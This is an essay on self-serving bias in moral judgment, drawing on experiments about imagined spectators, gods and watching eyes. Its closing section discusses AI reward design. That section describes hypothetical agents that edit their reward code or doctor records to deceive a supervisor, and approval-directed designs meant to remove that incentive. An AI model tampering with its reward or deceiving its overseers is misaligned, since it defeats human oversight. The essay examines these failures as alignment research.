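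Some hypocrisy is meant for real spectators. Spiekermann describes an experiment by Ockenfels and Werner in which 701 members of the public, recruited through a German newspaper, said how they would divide either 1,000 or 3,000 euros with a recipient. Of those with 3,000 euros, 7.6 per cent said they would give exactly 500 when the recipient wouldn't learn the total, compared with 2.6 per cent when the recipient would. A recipient who didn't know the total could mistake 500 euros for an even split of 1,000. The people who chose this amount may not have been deceiving themselves.

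Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno compared how people judge their own acts with how they judge a stranger's. Participants could give themselves an easy task and leave a tedious one to somebody else. Those who did so judged it fairer than did people who watched a stranger do the same thing. In a 2008 study, the two psychologists asked some participants to hold a string of digits in memory while they judged. These participants judged themselves as harshly as they judged others, which suggests that making excuses for oneself takes mental effort.

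If that is right, it reverses part of Smith's account. He thought that passion bends our view in the moment and that a cooler view comes later, but in this study the quick reaction was honest and the excuse took time and effort. The manager might then do better to trust her first twinge of guilt than the conclusion she reaches after an hour's thought. But the evidence is thin. The load study was small, and a related finding by the same pair is in doubt. In 2007 they reported that people extend their leniency to members of their own group, even a group formed minutes earlier. Robertson and colleagues tried to replicate this in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* (2024), with 610 people in newly formed groups and 606 in political ones. They found some bias between groups, but not the original pattern. FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, an entry in a public record of replications,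 lists this as the only attempt and marks it as failed.

### Choosing the standard

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the file of a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. One person in each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy, and said what settlement they thought was fair. Then the two bargained, and delay cost them both money.

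When participants learned their roles before reading the file, plaintiffs guessed that the award would be about $18,500 higher than defendants did, and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. When they read the file first and learned their roles afterwards, the gap was about $6,900 and 6 per cent of pairs failed to settle. The incentives during the bargaining were the same in both cases, so most of the bias must have arisen while people were reading and deciding which details mattered.

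This bias mainly distorts how people see the facts, or how much weight they give them, because both sides were trying to predict the same judge. In a 1997 review, Babcock and Loewenstein reported that telling people about the bias didn't remove it. Asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case worked better. For the manager, that would mean writing down the best case for her colleague before deciding what she deserves. Like Smith's rules, the exercise would help most if she did it before she knew which of them would be dividing the bonus.

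An experiment can show clearly that a standard has moved only if participants have no room to distort the facts. Konow came close to this in the study that accompanied his model. In the relevant part, as Spiekermann describes it, everyone folded ten letters and stuffed them into envelopes, with more than enough time to finish. The experimenter then credited each dictator with 55 to 75 cents a letter and each recipient with 25 to 45 cents, and told them all that the rates were arbitrary. The dictator then divided the pair's pooled credits.

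The piles of letters were equal, so a dictator could hardly persuade herself that she had done more work. But she could decide that the money should be divided according to credits, since she had more of them. On average, dictators kept 59 per cent. Selfishness alone could have explained this, so Konow gave them an unexpected second task. Each dictator now divided a pot between two strangers whose credits exactly matched those of the first pair, and gained nothing however she divided it.

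On average, the dictators still gave more to the stranger with the higher rate. Spiekermann reports that 39 per cent of them showed this bias, after some exclusions for choices that didn't fit the theory. In a control group, people who hadn't first divided money for themselves split it equally between strangers. The dictators had apparently come to believe in the standard they had used to justify their own share.

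This resembles the manager's example, where last year's excuse becomes this year's honest view. But the change happened within one session, and nobody checked whether the belief lasted. Spiekermann also acknowledges that some dictators may have identified with the stranger whose position matched their own. Konow estimates that self-serving bias accounted for almost two-thirds of the unfairness in the experiment, and remarks that Smith's "half the disorders of human life" might be too low. The estimate is weak evidence about human life in general, since it describes how students divided a few dollars.

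People can also change their view of what others accept as fair. Spiekermann describes an experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez in which a proposer could offer an even split of $10, a split of $8 to $2 in her own favour, or a coin toss to decide between those two splits. The receiver could reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. Nearly everybody thought the even split was fair and the $8–$2 split unfair, but 81 per cent of proposers thought the coin toss was fair, compared with 51 per cent of receivers. Proposers also guessed that 76 per cent of receivers would approve of the toss, while receivers put the figure at 46 per cent. A proposer who imagined an onlooker's opinion would have reached a conclusion that suited her, because she was wrong about what people think.

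Political sympathies can bias moral judgment, as money can. In *The Motivated Use of Moral Principles* (2009), Uhlmann and colleagues asked people whether it would be right to kill one man to save a hundred. The man's name suggested that he was black in one version, and white and rich in the other. Politically liberal participants were more willing to sacrifice the man with the white-sounding name. Conservatives didn't show this difference, but they were more willing to excuse unintended civilian deaths when American soldiers had killed Iraqis than when Iraqi insurgents had killed Americans.

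None of these participants stood to gain anything, so their motives were closer to what Smith called faction than to greed. Both groups could appeal to two respectable principles, that numbers count and that one may not sacrifice an innocent person, and they used whichever suited the case. When liberals judged both versions of the first story one after the other, they largely stuck to the principle they had used first. They were unwilling to be openly inconsistent, so the principle they held depended on the order of the cases. Checking whether a judge's verdicts agree with each other may therefore miss corruption. A manager who has just excused herself, for example, may pass the check by excusing the next manager as well.

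### Remembering

In the first edition of his book, Smith compared the judge within to a looking-glass and complained that it flatters. Konow quotes his remark that nothing is "such a smoother of wrinkles as is every man's imagination" when it comes to blemishes of character. Smith later dropped the passage. People also seem to remember themselves as better than they were.

In *Motivated Misremembering of Selfish Decisions* (2020), Carlson and colleagues had people divide money with strangers and later asked them to recall how much they had given. Across five experiments with 3,190 participants, people tended to remember giving more than they had, even when accurate recall earned them money. The error occurred mainly among people who had given less than they personally thought fair, whether their standard was high or low. It disappeared when people didn't feel responsible for the unfair division.

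Here the dictators misremembered what they had done but kept their standard. If they had lowered it to fit their behaviour, they would have had nothing to hide from themselves, so the misremembering is a sign that they still held it. The manager would similarly recall a 70–30 split as something like 65–35. She would see her mistake in the payroll records, and it would hurt because she still believes in equal pay for equal work.

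In their game between the Man Yesterday and the Man Today, Meardon and Ortmann assumed that the Man Today knows what the Man Yesterday did and only has to decide how hard to think about it. But if the Man Today misremembers, he can judge in a way that feels honest and still let the Man Yesterday off lightly.

### What fraud and failed replications have removed

Research on dishonesty, a neighbouring field that uses many of the same ideas, has lost some of its best-known results. In 2012 Lisa Shu and colleagues, including Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely, reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top rather than the bottom. They later failed to replicate the effect themselves. In 2021 the blog *Data Colada* showed that somebody had fabricated data in the paper's field experiment, which used car mileage figures from an insurance company, and the journal retracted the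 paper. Ariely, who had supplied those data, denied fabricating them.

In 2023 the same blog presented evidence of tampering in four papers co-authored by Gino, including another experiment in the retracted paper. Harvard investigated, concluded that she had committed research misconduct, and revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino denies the charge. Resting any claim about self-deceit on her data would be unwise until someone else has reproduced the result.

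Another result is in doubt because it failed to replicate, though there was no finding of fraud. Mazar, Amir and Ariely reported in 2008 that people who first tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less on a puzzle task than people who recalled ten books they had read at school, claiming to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles. *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* describes 25 attempts to repeat the experiment, with 5,786 participants in all. In the main analysis, people who had recalled the commandments claimed to have solved 0.11 more puzzles than those who had recalled books.

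The signature and commandments studies seemed to show that a brief reminder of morality at the right moment makes people honest, but they no longer support that conclusion. Smith's remedy doesn't depend on it, because he wanted people to fix rules in their minds through long habit. But Batson's mirror was also a brief prompt, and he tested it on groups of about the size that produced many of psychology's false positives. Until someone repeats the mirror studies with several hundred people, they are better treated as tentative evidence about how self-examination works.

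Neither Gino nor Ariely co-wrote the experiments described earlier in this section. The evidence on wilful ignorance is the strongest, because independent teams have reproduced the effect many times with thousands of participants. They have also shown that the original explanation accounts for less of the effect than first thought. The misremembering result comes from a large sample but mostly from one team. A changed standard is the most serious kind of corruption and among the least thoroughly tested. Konow's evidence for it comes from well-designed experiments, but there is much less of it.

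### People with no stake

Konow calls uninvolved third parties "quasi-spectators" because they are real people who only approximate the ideal spectator. An experimenter typically pays them a fixed fee to divide money between two strangers, so their decision doesn't affect their own earnings. Konow argues that their judgment should be better than that of the spectator imagined by someone with a stake in the outcome.

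Several findings support him. In his own dictator experiment, third parties gave people less than dictators in similar positions took for themselves, and most third parties divided the money in proportion to the work each person had done. Third parties also agree with each other more than people with a stake do. In a study using written scenarios, the average judgment of uninvolved people fell between those of the two opposing sides, as one would expect if each side were biased in its own favor.

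People with a stake in an outcome seem to share the moral principles of third parties. Konow reports that they act on these principles, even fairly complicated ones, but that self-interest also influences them. Smith would have predicted roughly this, since in his account people learn their standards from one another.

Information helps third parties agree, but its effect on people with a stake is less certain. Babcock and Loewenstein found that it can increase their bias and make disputes worse, because it gives each side more facts to choose from. Konow found that relevant information brought both third parties and people with a stake closer to agreement and reduced the latter's bias, while irrelevant information didn't help. The manager would therefore learn more from a one-page count of who did what than from a year of emails.

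Third parties can be biased too. Aguiar, Becker and Miller gave three people sums that were not all equal, then paid one of them a fixed fee to divide more money between the other two. Dividers who had started with the same amount as one of the others favoured that person. Chavanne, McCabe and Paganelli tested whether dividers would favour someone who had got their starting money the same way they had, by earning it or as a gift, and found no such bias. Konow recommends asking many third parties, because any one of them may be partial or careless. He also cites an experiment by Schram and Charness in which advice from anonymous third parties changed what decision-makers did.

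Smith's spectator has to be well informed as well as disinterested, but having no stake doesn't make people well informed. In Exley and Kessler's control condition, the choosers were quasi-spectators in Konow's sense, and about half of them didn't click to find out how their choice would affect the two strangers. They weren't indifferent to the strangers' welfare, because when Exley and Kessler simply showed people the payoffs, and one option was better for both players, 98 per cent chose it. The manager's friend would probably judge the split fairly if she handed him both work records, but he may not ask to see them.

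## Experiments on imagined watchers and judges

The party zealots Smith described imagined a God who shared their hatreds. Ordinary believers are good subjects for studying the same habit, because they consult a judge they can't see and can tell a researcher what they think his opinions are. The suspicion that people make gods in their own likeness goes back to the Greek philosopher Xenophanes. *The faces of God in America* quotes his remark that horses would draw their gods like horses.

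### What believers think God thinks

Epley, Converse and colleagues (2009) reported seven studies in *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric than estimates of other people's beliefs*. The first four were surveys of Boston rail commuters, University of Chicago students and a national sample of Americans. Participants rated their own position on issues such as abortion and the Iraq War, and estimated the positions of God and of people such as Bill Gates, President George W. Bush and the average American. Their own views consistently correlated more strongly with the views they ascribed to God than with those they ascribed to other people.

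That could happen because believers take their views from God. Yong (2009), in *Creating God in one's own image*, reports that participants gave their own opinion first, so that they wouldn't state God's view and then match it. But years of sermons could already have shaped their opinions. In the next two studies, the researchers therefore tried to change people's own views and see whether the views they attributed to God changed too.

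In one experiment, 145 people read arguments about affirmative action. Some read a strong argument for it (it counters bias in the workplace) and a weak one against. Others read a strong argument against it (it is reverse discrimination) and a weak one in favour (Britney and Paris agreed with it). The first group supported the policy more and was also more likely to think that God supported it. In the other experiment, 59 people wrote a speech for or against their own view of the death penalty and delivered it to a camera. Their attitudes moved towards the position they had argued, and so did their estimates of God's attitude. Across the two experiments, participants' estimates of other people's views did not move as consistently.

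Part of this has an innocent explanation. Someone who believes that God is never wrong, and who becomes convinced that affirmative action is just, ought to conclude that God thinks so too. They need not conclude the same about Bill Gates, who can be wrong. Smith's spectator is like God here, because anyone who sincerely thinks a split is fair should expect a well-informed and disinterested onlooker to agree. So I don't think people's agreement with their ideal judge proves that they have corrupted it, though it does mean they are unlikely to discover a mistake by consulting it.

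The speech experiment is harder to explain away. Being assigned a speech against the death penalty is no evidence that the death penalty is wrong. The speakers may have thought of some good arguments while writing, but they were looking only for arguments on one side. The experimenter's task changed the opinion they imagined God to hold.

In the last study, 17 people in a brain scanner reported their own views, God's and the average American's on a list of social issues. The medial prefrontal cortex, a region that is more active when people think about themselves than about others, was about equally active for their own views and God's, and less active for the average American's. This is the weakest evidence of projection among the seven studies, because the sample is tiny and believers who had adopted God's views as their own might produce the same scans.

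*Believers’ inferences about God’s beliefs are uniquely egocentric*, a University of Chicago paper, compares God's presumed views to a faulty compass that may "point people further in whatever direction they are already facing". It also allows that these views might guide people who are unsure of their own.

### Where believers disagree with Jesus

Ross, Lelkes and Russell (2012), in *How Christians Reconcile Their Personal Political Views*, found that American Christians admit to disagreements with Jesus, which they would not do if they simply copied their own opinions onto God. They asked members of an online survey panel to place themselves on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 100 (extremely conservative), and then to place Jesus as he would be if he were alive today. The averages below are for 213 liberal and 261 conservative Christians.

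| | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own views | 20.8 | 77.1 | 56.3 |
| Views ascribed to Jesus | 27.0 | 72.8 | 45.8 |

The second gap is about four-fifths as large as the first. It would be close to zero if the two groups had based their picture of Jesus only on the same Gospels. The correlation between a person's own position and the one they gave Jesus was 0.70 overall, 0.76 among people who called Christianity very central to their identity, and 0.55 among the rest.

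Conservatives said that Jesus would be more liberal than they were about taxing the rich to help the poor and about easing the lives of illegal immigrants. Liberals said he would be more conservative than they were about abortion and gay marriage. On the issues each group was comfortable with, it thought Jesus would take its own position further. Liberals thought he would be even keener on redistribution, and conservatives thought he would be even stricter about marriage. A judge who asks more of people than they manage can still make them feel guilty, but on these issues he could only make liberals feel guilty about not being liberal enough and conservatives about not being conservative enough.

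Participants could also live with the disagreements they admitted by giving them less weight. Ross and his colleagues asked whether Jesus's teachings on personal morality or on fellowship and care for the less fortunate mattered more to being a good Christian. Half of the liberals and two-thirds of the conservatives said that both mattered equally. Among the rest, liberals favored fellowship by more than four to one, and conservatives favored morality by about three to two. The manager could similarly concede that her onlooker would prefer an even split, but give that verdict less weight by deciding that what he really values in a manager is keeping clients happy.

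### Projection, selection or influence

A survey can't show how the agreement came about, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge. People may project their politics onto Jesus, their faith may shape their politics, or family and community may shape both. People also choose their congregations. *When Ingroups Aren’t “In”* cites the sociologists Hout and Fischer, who argue that liberals and moderates have been leaving American churches because they associate religion with conservatism, but have kept their private beliefs. Those who leave can keep their idea of God and no longer spend Sundays with people who would dispute it.

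I think all three processes are at work. The speech experiment is good evidence of projection, at least during a laboratory session. The admitted disagreements are evidence of influence. If scripture and preaching didn't shape how conservatives picture Jesus, they would have little reason to think him more generous to immigrants than they are. Ross and colleagues also found that, across the four issues, Catholics placed Jesus an average of 23.6 points from themselves and Protestants 19.4. A church's official positions may make it harder for its members to assume that Jesus agrees with them, but the difference is small, and the survey didn't ask about the reason.

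People don't always imagine God as their doctrine describes him. *How children and adults represent God's mind* (Heiphetz, Lane and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which students heard a story about God listening to two birds beside an airport. A jet lands, so loud that the birds can't hear each other. Retelling the story, one student said that God couldn't hear the birds either. Many others made similar mistakes, although most of the students said, when asked directly, that God can hear things from far away. The story may have encouraged these mistakes by describing God as a listener. But the experiment suggests that when people picture a judge they define as all-knowing, they can imagine him knowing only about as much as a person standing in the same place. The same might be true of Smith's spectator, who is also well informed by definition.

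Nearly all of Epley's participants were American Christians. In *God's mind on morality*, McNamara, Senanayake and colleagues (2021) studied other believers, including indigenous iTaukei Fijians. The iTaukei hold that nobody can know another person's mind and that it is rude to guess aloud. When they judge wrongdoing, they give more weight to outcomes than Westerners do. The researchers told people stories in which someone meant harm and failed, or did harm by accident, and asked how God would respond. North Americans expected God to punish worse intentions more severely, with no clear effect of the outcome. The iTaukei expected God to punish worse outcomes more severely, with no clear effect of intention. Indo-Fijians, whose ancestors came from India, expected both to count.

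When the iTaukei listed what the Christian God likes and dislikes, about a quarter of the items used words for a person's spirit or settled character, compared with 2 per cent of the items for their ancestral spirits. They seem to have accepted the missionaries' description of a God who looks into hearts, but expected him to judge as their neighbours would. This fits Smith's view that people build the inner judge from the people around them. It is weaker evidence that individuals reshape God to suit themselves, because the comparison is between whole societies.

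### Pictures of eyes

Smith thought that the man within often needs a real spectator to wake him. A picture of eyes is a very simple substitute for a spectator, and early experiments suggested that it worked. Haley and Fessler found that people gave more in a dictator game when the computer screen showed stylised eyes. *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* recounts that Bateson and colleagues found that people in a university tea room paid more into an honesty box when the picture above it showed eyes instead of flowers. Other researchers reported that pictures of eyes reduced littering and bicycle theft.

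The effect on generosity has not held up well. In 2017 Northover and colleagues pooled the generosity experiments in two meta-analyses and found no overall increase in giving. *No effect of ‘watching eyes’* reports no increase in an experiment with 355 people, enough to give a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as an earlier one. Participants in another condition, who made their choice publicly, felt more observed but didn't give more either. This result is harder to reconcile with Smith's account than the failure of the pictures, though many earlier studies had found that people are more generous when somebody really is watching.

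The results for rule-breaking are better. According to *Big brother*, a meta-analysis found that images of eyes reduced antisocial behaviour by 35 per cent and cameras by 16 per cent. Eyes may work mainly by reminding people of a rule, which would make them more effective where the rule is exact. Someone who steals a bicycle knows exactly which rule applies, but a player in a dictator game who gives a stranger nothing breaks no rule. This explanation would fit Smith's distinction between the exact rules of justice and the loose rules of generosity, but it is a guess made after the results were known.

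It is also unclear whether pictures of eyes appeal to people's conscience or make them afraid of getting caught. *Watching eyes do not stop dogs stealing food* notes that the effect seems to depend on whether being watched could have real consequences, which suggests fear. On the other hand, if fear were the cause, cameras should deter theft better than pictures do, because only a camera can identify a thief. Batson's mirror experiment would be better evidence for Smith than the pictures are if someone repeated it with a larger sample, because nobody could mistake a mirror for a witness.

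*Do Images of ‘Watching Eyes’ Induce Behaviour That Is More Pro-Social* raises the possibility that even where eyes change behaviour, they only make people follow local custom. The other managers at the firm all keep the larger share, so if a poster of eyes over the manager's desk made her think of her colleagues, it would encourage her to take the 70 points.

A few researchers have asked people to imagine eyes instead of showing them a picture, which is closer to what Smith had in mind. *Imagined eye cue increased altruistic behavior toward charity instead of stranger* reports that imagining eyes made people more altruistic toward a charity but not toward a stranger. It would be unwise to rely on this result until others have repeated it, given what happened when the picture experiments were repeated.

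### Reminders of God

Believers already think God is watching them, so researchers have tried reminding them of him, a technique called priming. In the best-known experiment, published by Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan in 2007, people unscrambled sentences containing words such as "divine" and then played a dictator game. They left the stranger about twice as much money as people who had unscrambled ordinary sentences.

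Cristina Gomes and Michael McCullough repeated the experiment in 2015, using a plan they had registered in advance, and found no effect. Meanwhile, a meta-analysis had concluded that religious priming does make people more helpful and generous. Van Elk, Matzke and colleagues (2015) re-analysed its data in *Meta-analyses are no substitute for registered replications*, using two methods of correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results and leave out null ones. The bias accounted for the entire effect under one method, but an effect remained under the other. They concluded that re-analysing old studies might not settle the question.

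Batara, Franco and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Religious Priming Concepts on Prosocial Behavior Towards Ingroup and Outgroup*, found that religious reminders increased helping in the Philippines, with no significant difference between helping one's own group and helping outsiders. But another positive result does little to resolve doubts about which results get published. The evidence that a few well-chosen words can prompt people to act on their conscience, like the evidence from the Ten Commandments study, is weaker than it seemed in 2008.

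### Gods who watch and punish

A standing belief may do more than a brief reminder. Lang, Purzycki and colleagues (2019), in *Moralizing gods, impartiality and religious parochialism across 15 societies*, tested 2,228 people, including foragers in Tanzania, herders in Kenya and Hindus in Mauritius. Participants played a dictator game with 10 coins, a die game with 30 coins or, in some cases, both. In the die game, each player sat alone with the coins, two cups and a die with two colours. For each coin, the player chose a cup in private and rolled the die. If one colour came up, the coin went into the chosen cup, and if the other came up, it went into the other cup. An honest player would end up with about 15 coins in each. But nobody else knew which cup the player had chosen, so cheating was as easy as with Batson's coin.

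In one round, the coins in one cup went to the player and those in the other to a stranger of the same religion in a distant village. In another round, one cup's coins went to the distant stranger and the other's to believers in the player's own community. The researchers also asked whether the player's god watches people and punishes them, and scored the answers from 0 to 1.

The odds that a coin would go to the stranger instead of the player were 26 per cent higher for players who scored 1 than for those who scored 0. The odds that it would go to the stranger instead of the player's neighbours were 22 per cent higher. For someone who would otherwise have given the stranger 13 of 30 coins, a 26 per cent increase in the odds means giving nearly 15. In the dictator game, players who scored 1 on belief gave the stranger about one more coin than those who scored 0. Neither belief in a god who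 rewards people nor people's relationship with the local police made a clear difference.

These are correlations, and *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers* points out that generous people may be more inclined to become religious. If believers attribute their own opinions to God, as Epley's results suggest, people who care a lot about cheating may also be more likely to imagine a God who punishes it. Lang and colleagues tried to settle the matter by reminding some participants of their god before they played, but in the games with distant believers these participants played no more fairly than those who had no reminder. The researchers reply that most players were already dividing the coins almost evenly, which left little room for improvement. That may be right, but the case for a causal effect still rests mainly on the correlations.

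The fairness did not clearly extend to people of other religions. In the die game, belief in a watchful god made no reliable difference when the other cup belonged to an outsider. In the dictator game, it was associated with about one extra coin for the outsider, but only after the researchers controlled for how close players felt to the other group. Players may have imagined some gods as caring less when outsiders were cheated, much as the spectators in Smith's warring nations saw nothing wrong with deceiving a foreign minister.

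### A strict judge with borrowed opinions

Lang and his colleagues measured how closely people thought their god watched them, while Epley and his colleagues measured what people thought God's opinions were. A person can believe in a god who sees everything, punishes severely and shares nearly all of that person's opinions. Belief in such a god would restrain people from breaking the rules they accept but do little to correct those rules.

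The experimenter set the rule in the die game, and no player could honestly think it allowed them to ignore the die. Affirmative action and the death penalty leave far more room for opinion. An imagined judge probably restrains people best when the rule is too exact for the judge's opinion to shift.

One result from McNamara and colleagues suggests that thinking about God can strengthen whatever standard people already have. The iTaukei who answered questions about God judged accidental harm more harshly than failed attempts to do harm, while the others judged the two about equally. North Americans who answered questions about God moved the other way, and thought a failed attempt deserved more punishment than even a successful one.

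Suppose the manager comes to believe in a God who sees the bonus sheet, and fears him so much that she never takes more than she thinks is fair. In Konow's model, with the numbers used earlier, she would take 55 points in the first year instead of 65. But if each year's convenient belief still became the next year's honest one, her idea of a fair share would keep rising by 5 points a year, and so would the share she imagined God considered fair. She would take all 100 points in the tenth year instead of the eighth, without ever having felt guilty.

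## An artificial agent rewarded by an imagined judge

Engineers who build an artificial agent have to decide what will reward it. Steven Byrnes, who proposed Approval Reward, has asked whether those rewards should include something like the human concern for what an imagined onlooker would think.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes supposes that someone has built a powerful AI that learns in the same way as the human brain. It pursues its reward ruthlessly, and it lies and hides what it has done whenever that helps. The programmers ask him what to change. They can choose any reward function, and Byrnes thinks this is their most important choice. People also learn from rewards, such as food and relief from pain, yet many turn out honest and kind. He wants to know which human rewards produce that result and whether a machine could have something similar,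 preferably without undesirable human traits such as bloodlust.

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes writes that today's language models show some of the behaviour typical of Approval Reward because they learned by imitating people. He takes no position on whether this behaviour will last as the models become more capable. An agent that learned mainly from rewards would have no Approval Reward unless programmers wrote it in, and he says nobody yet knows how to do that.

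### From approval to pride

Suppose the manager greatly admires Ruth, who ran the department before her and always divided bonuses fairly. When Ruth looks at the manager and is pleased with her, the manager's brain treats Ruth's pleasure as a reward, much as it treats food. When Ruth looks disappointed, the reward is negative. After enough of these meetings, the manager wants Ruth to like her and what she does.

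The reward then spreads to situations that resemble those meetings. People who fear spiders get jittery when they see one, and also when somebody tells them one is behind them. Byrnes thinks that just imagining Ruth's pleasure gives the manager some reward in the same way. Imagining it is quick and easy, so she gets into the habit of thinking about how she would look to Ruth. He guesses that Approval Reward fires thousands of times a day in most people, often when they are alone.

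Byrnes thinks pride comes from this habit. The manager plans an even split, pictures Ruth approving, and feels good at once, although Ruth will never see the bonus sheet. Over the years the manager comes to think of herself as fair and enjoys the thought. Byrnes explains patience the same way. He thinks somebody saving up for a car is usually enjoying some pride already, even though they seem to be accepting discomfort now in return for a benefit in three months.

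The theory also explains why people have desires about their own desires. The manager wants the extra 20 points, but when she imagines how that desire would look to Ruth, she may wish she were less greedy. According to Byrnes, the desires that people endorse are roughly those that would impress their friends and idols if those people could read minds. Although friends can't read minds, a person's own reward function does respond to what that person is thinking.

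An engineer with a reward button cannot see her robot's intentions. Suppose she secretly presses the button whenever she notices the robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to get itself noticed following the rules, and to deceive her if that works better. Approval Reward could penalise the intention to deceive before the robot acts.

Smith similarly distinguished between wanting praise and wanting to deserve it, and denied that the second comes entirely from the first. Byrnes's theory connects the two more closely. A person who takes pride in a virtue may act on it when everyone around them disapproves, but in his view the pride grew out of a lifetime of receiving approval.

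### The evidence for Approval Reward

The Approval Reward hypothesis has to explain how the brain could connect a thought such as "Ruth is pleased with me" to a reward. Genes can't specify that connection, because people learn everything they know about particular individuals. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) suggests that innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem respond to simple signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or eye contact. For a fraction of a second, the brain stops attending to its own bodily feelings. If the sight of Ruth calls up the idea of pleasure at that moment, the circuits treat the pleasure as hers. They then issue a reward if the manager regards Ruth as a friend, and a penalty if she regards Ruth as an enemy. The effect is stronger when the encounter feels important, so a boss's mood matters more than a neighbour's.

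This much would only make the manager want Ruth to be happy. According to Byrnes, she wants Ruth to be pleased with *her* because the circuit responds most strongly when somebody makes eye contact or walks up and says hello. At those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about her, so the brain doesn't need a separate detector for approval.

For Smith, sympathy required people to imagine themselves in another person's situation. The process Byrnes describes is faster and involuntary, and may be only a learned association between a person and a feeling. Either way, the reward depends on an impression of Ruth's feelings that the manager's own mind produces.

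Byrnes had already argued in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022) that the wish to be liked or admired is innate. Children crave admiration from a very young age, even when it brings no obvious benefit, and adults also want it for its own sake. Byrnes says he would be happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought highly of him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for his career. He believes the wish exists in every culture, though its strength varies a lot and some psychopaths seem to lack it. Sensitivity to pain also varies, whereas nearly everybody learns to scratch an itch with their fingernails. Rodent studies have also found cell groups in the hypothalamus that control social behaviour.

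These observations support an innate wish for approval better than they support the particular circuit. Byrnes says he becomes less confident as his account goes on, and he calls his specific examples of social instincts "oversimplified at best". He doesn't know which cells would distinguish friends from enemies. Rats free trapped companions if they feel friendly towards them, but he points out that they might do this simply because they find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding. The step from real to imagined approval, which matters most here, rests largely on introspection. Byrnes notices that he feels proudest at the exact moment he imagines a friend being impressed. A May 2026 preprint still describes the theory as a sketch.

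### How an agent could leave its judge alone

Suppose the theory is right and engineers could copy the mechanism. An agent rewarded by a judge would not necessarily end up corrupting the judge. Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) explains how the agent's design can remove the incentive. Byrnes sets out the argument in four steps in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). The earlier agent that divides 100 points can illustrate them. Its reward is the number of points it keeps, minus two for every point it keeps above 50.

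1. The agent tries to maximise its reward signal, and it can edit the code that calculates the signal. An even split would earn it 50. If it deletes the penalty and keeps everything, the signal will read 100, so it deletes the penalty. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading, a term for getting a reward by interfering with its source.

2. The agent uses its current reward function to judge what each plan would lead to. Deleting the penalty and keeping all 100 points now scores 100 − 100 = 0, because the penalty still applies while the agent is choosing. The even split still scores 50. The agent could edit the code, but it has no reason to.

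3. The engineers replace the formula with the goal of winning a human supervisor's approval. She would think an even split fair. But if the agent doctors the records to show that it did nine-tenths of the work, she will think it generous for keeping only 70 points. Judging plans by its current values doesn't help, because what it currently values is her eventual approval, and the doctored records will secure it. This is the hard problem of wireheading.

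4. The agent chooses according to what the supervisor, as she is now, would think of each plan if she knew about it. She would be pleased after the agent had fooled her, but she doesn't approve of being fooled. The agent therefore leaves the records alone.

The fourth kind of agent is approval-directed, an idea from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. His *Approval directed agents* describes an agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Christiano thinks such an agent would fail gracefully. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions carelessly, Arthur would do lacklustre work, and Hugh would soon notice unless he had approved of Arthur hiding it. By contrast, an agent with a mistaken goal of its own would have a reason to hide the mistake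 from Hugh.

### Alex and the Hugh he imagines

Byrnes argues that human pride already works in the fourth way. In his example, Alex takes pride in his honesty and greatly admires a man, also called Hugh, who prizes honesty. A little praise from Hugh would delight Alex, who is also sure he could trick Hugh into thinking him more honest than he is.

When Alex considers the trick, he imagines what Hugh would think of it, and the Hugh he imagines is appalled. The real Hugh might never find out, but the imagined Hugh knows about the trick because Alex is thinking about it. The plan therefore feels bad to Alex before he has done anything, and he gives it up. If he cared only about Hugh's future opinion, the trick would be a good plan.

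Byrnes adds in a footnote, "Or maybe he will anyway!", since Alex may have other motives that outweigh his pride. He claims only that the imagined disapproval is a real consideration against the plan. The same would be true of Smith's litigant, who wanted to win his lawsuit badly enough to bribe the judges. If he imagined someone he admired watching him hand over the money, the bribe would be unpleasant in itself, even if it won him the case.

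The same reasoning applies if Alex considers deliberately training himself to picture a more lenient Hugh. The Hugh he pictures today would object to that plan too. An artificial agent that judged plans this way would have no more reason to deliberately rewrite its judge than the agent in the second step had to delete its penalty.

But this protects the judge only from changes that the agent considers as plans and recognises for what they are. If Alex thinks of the trick as making a good first impression, he will describe it that way to the imagined Hugh, who may not object. The manager never planned to lower her onlooker's standards either. In the model based on Konow's work, she made one small excuse each year, and her idea of a fair share still rose.

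### The limits of a stand-in

A machine would also need a substitute for Hugh. Byrnes points out that even one person going about the day considers several plans a second, or millions a year. An AI doing a lot of work might need billions or trillions of evaluations, and its plans would be hard for any human to read. So the agent would have to learn to predict the supervisor's reactions, and its predictions might differ from what she thinks. Alex has the same problem, because his conduct depends on what he believes about Hugh, who may care less about honesty than Alex supposes.

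The second limit Byrnes describes applies even to an accurate stand-in, which understands only what the real person understands. He imagines an AI that is inventing new nanotechnology and wonders about "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The supervisor has no idea what the words mean, so an accurate model of her can't judge whether the plan is good. Demski had also asked how approval-directed agents could compete with agents that are free to plan ahead.

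Christiano accepted that whichever of the two is less able, Arthur or Hugh, limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. In chess, Arthur would choose moves that looked good to Hugh, even if Arthur could see better ones. Christiano hoped to raise the limit by having Arthur predict what Hugh would say if he had hours to think, powerful computers and many assistants, or by having Hugh judge much smaller steps. Byrnes doubts that the training methods Christiano later developed would work very well, but has no solution of his own.

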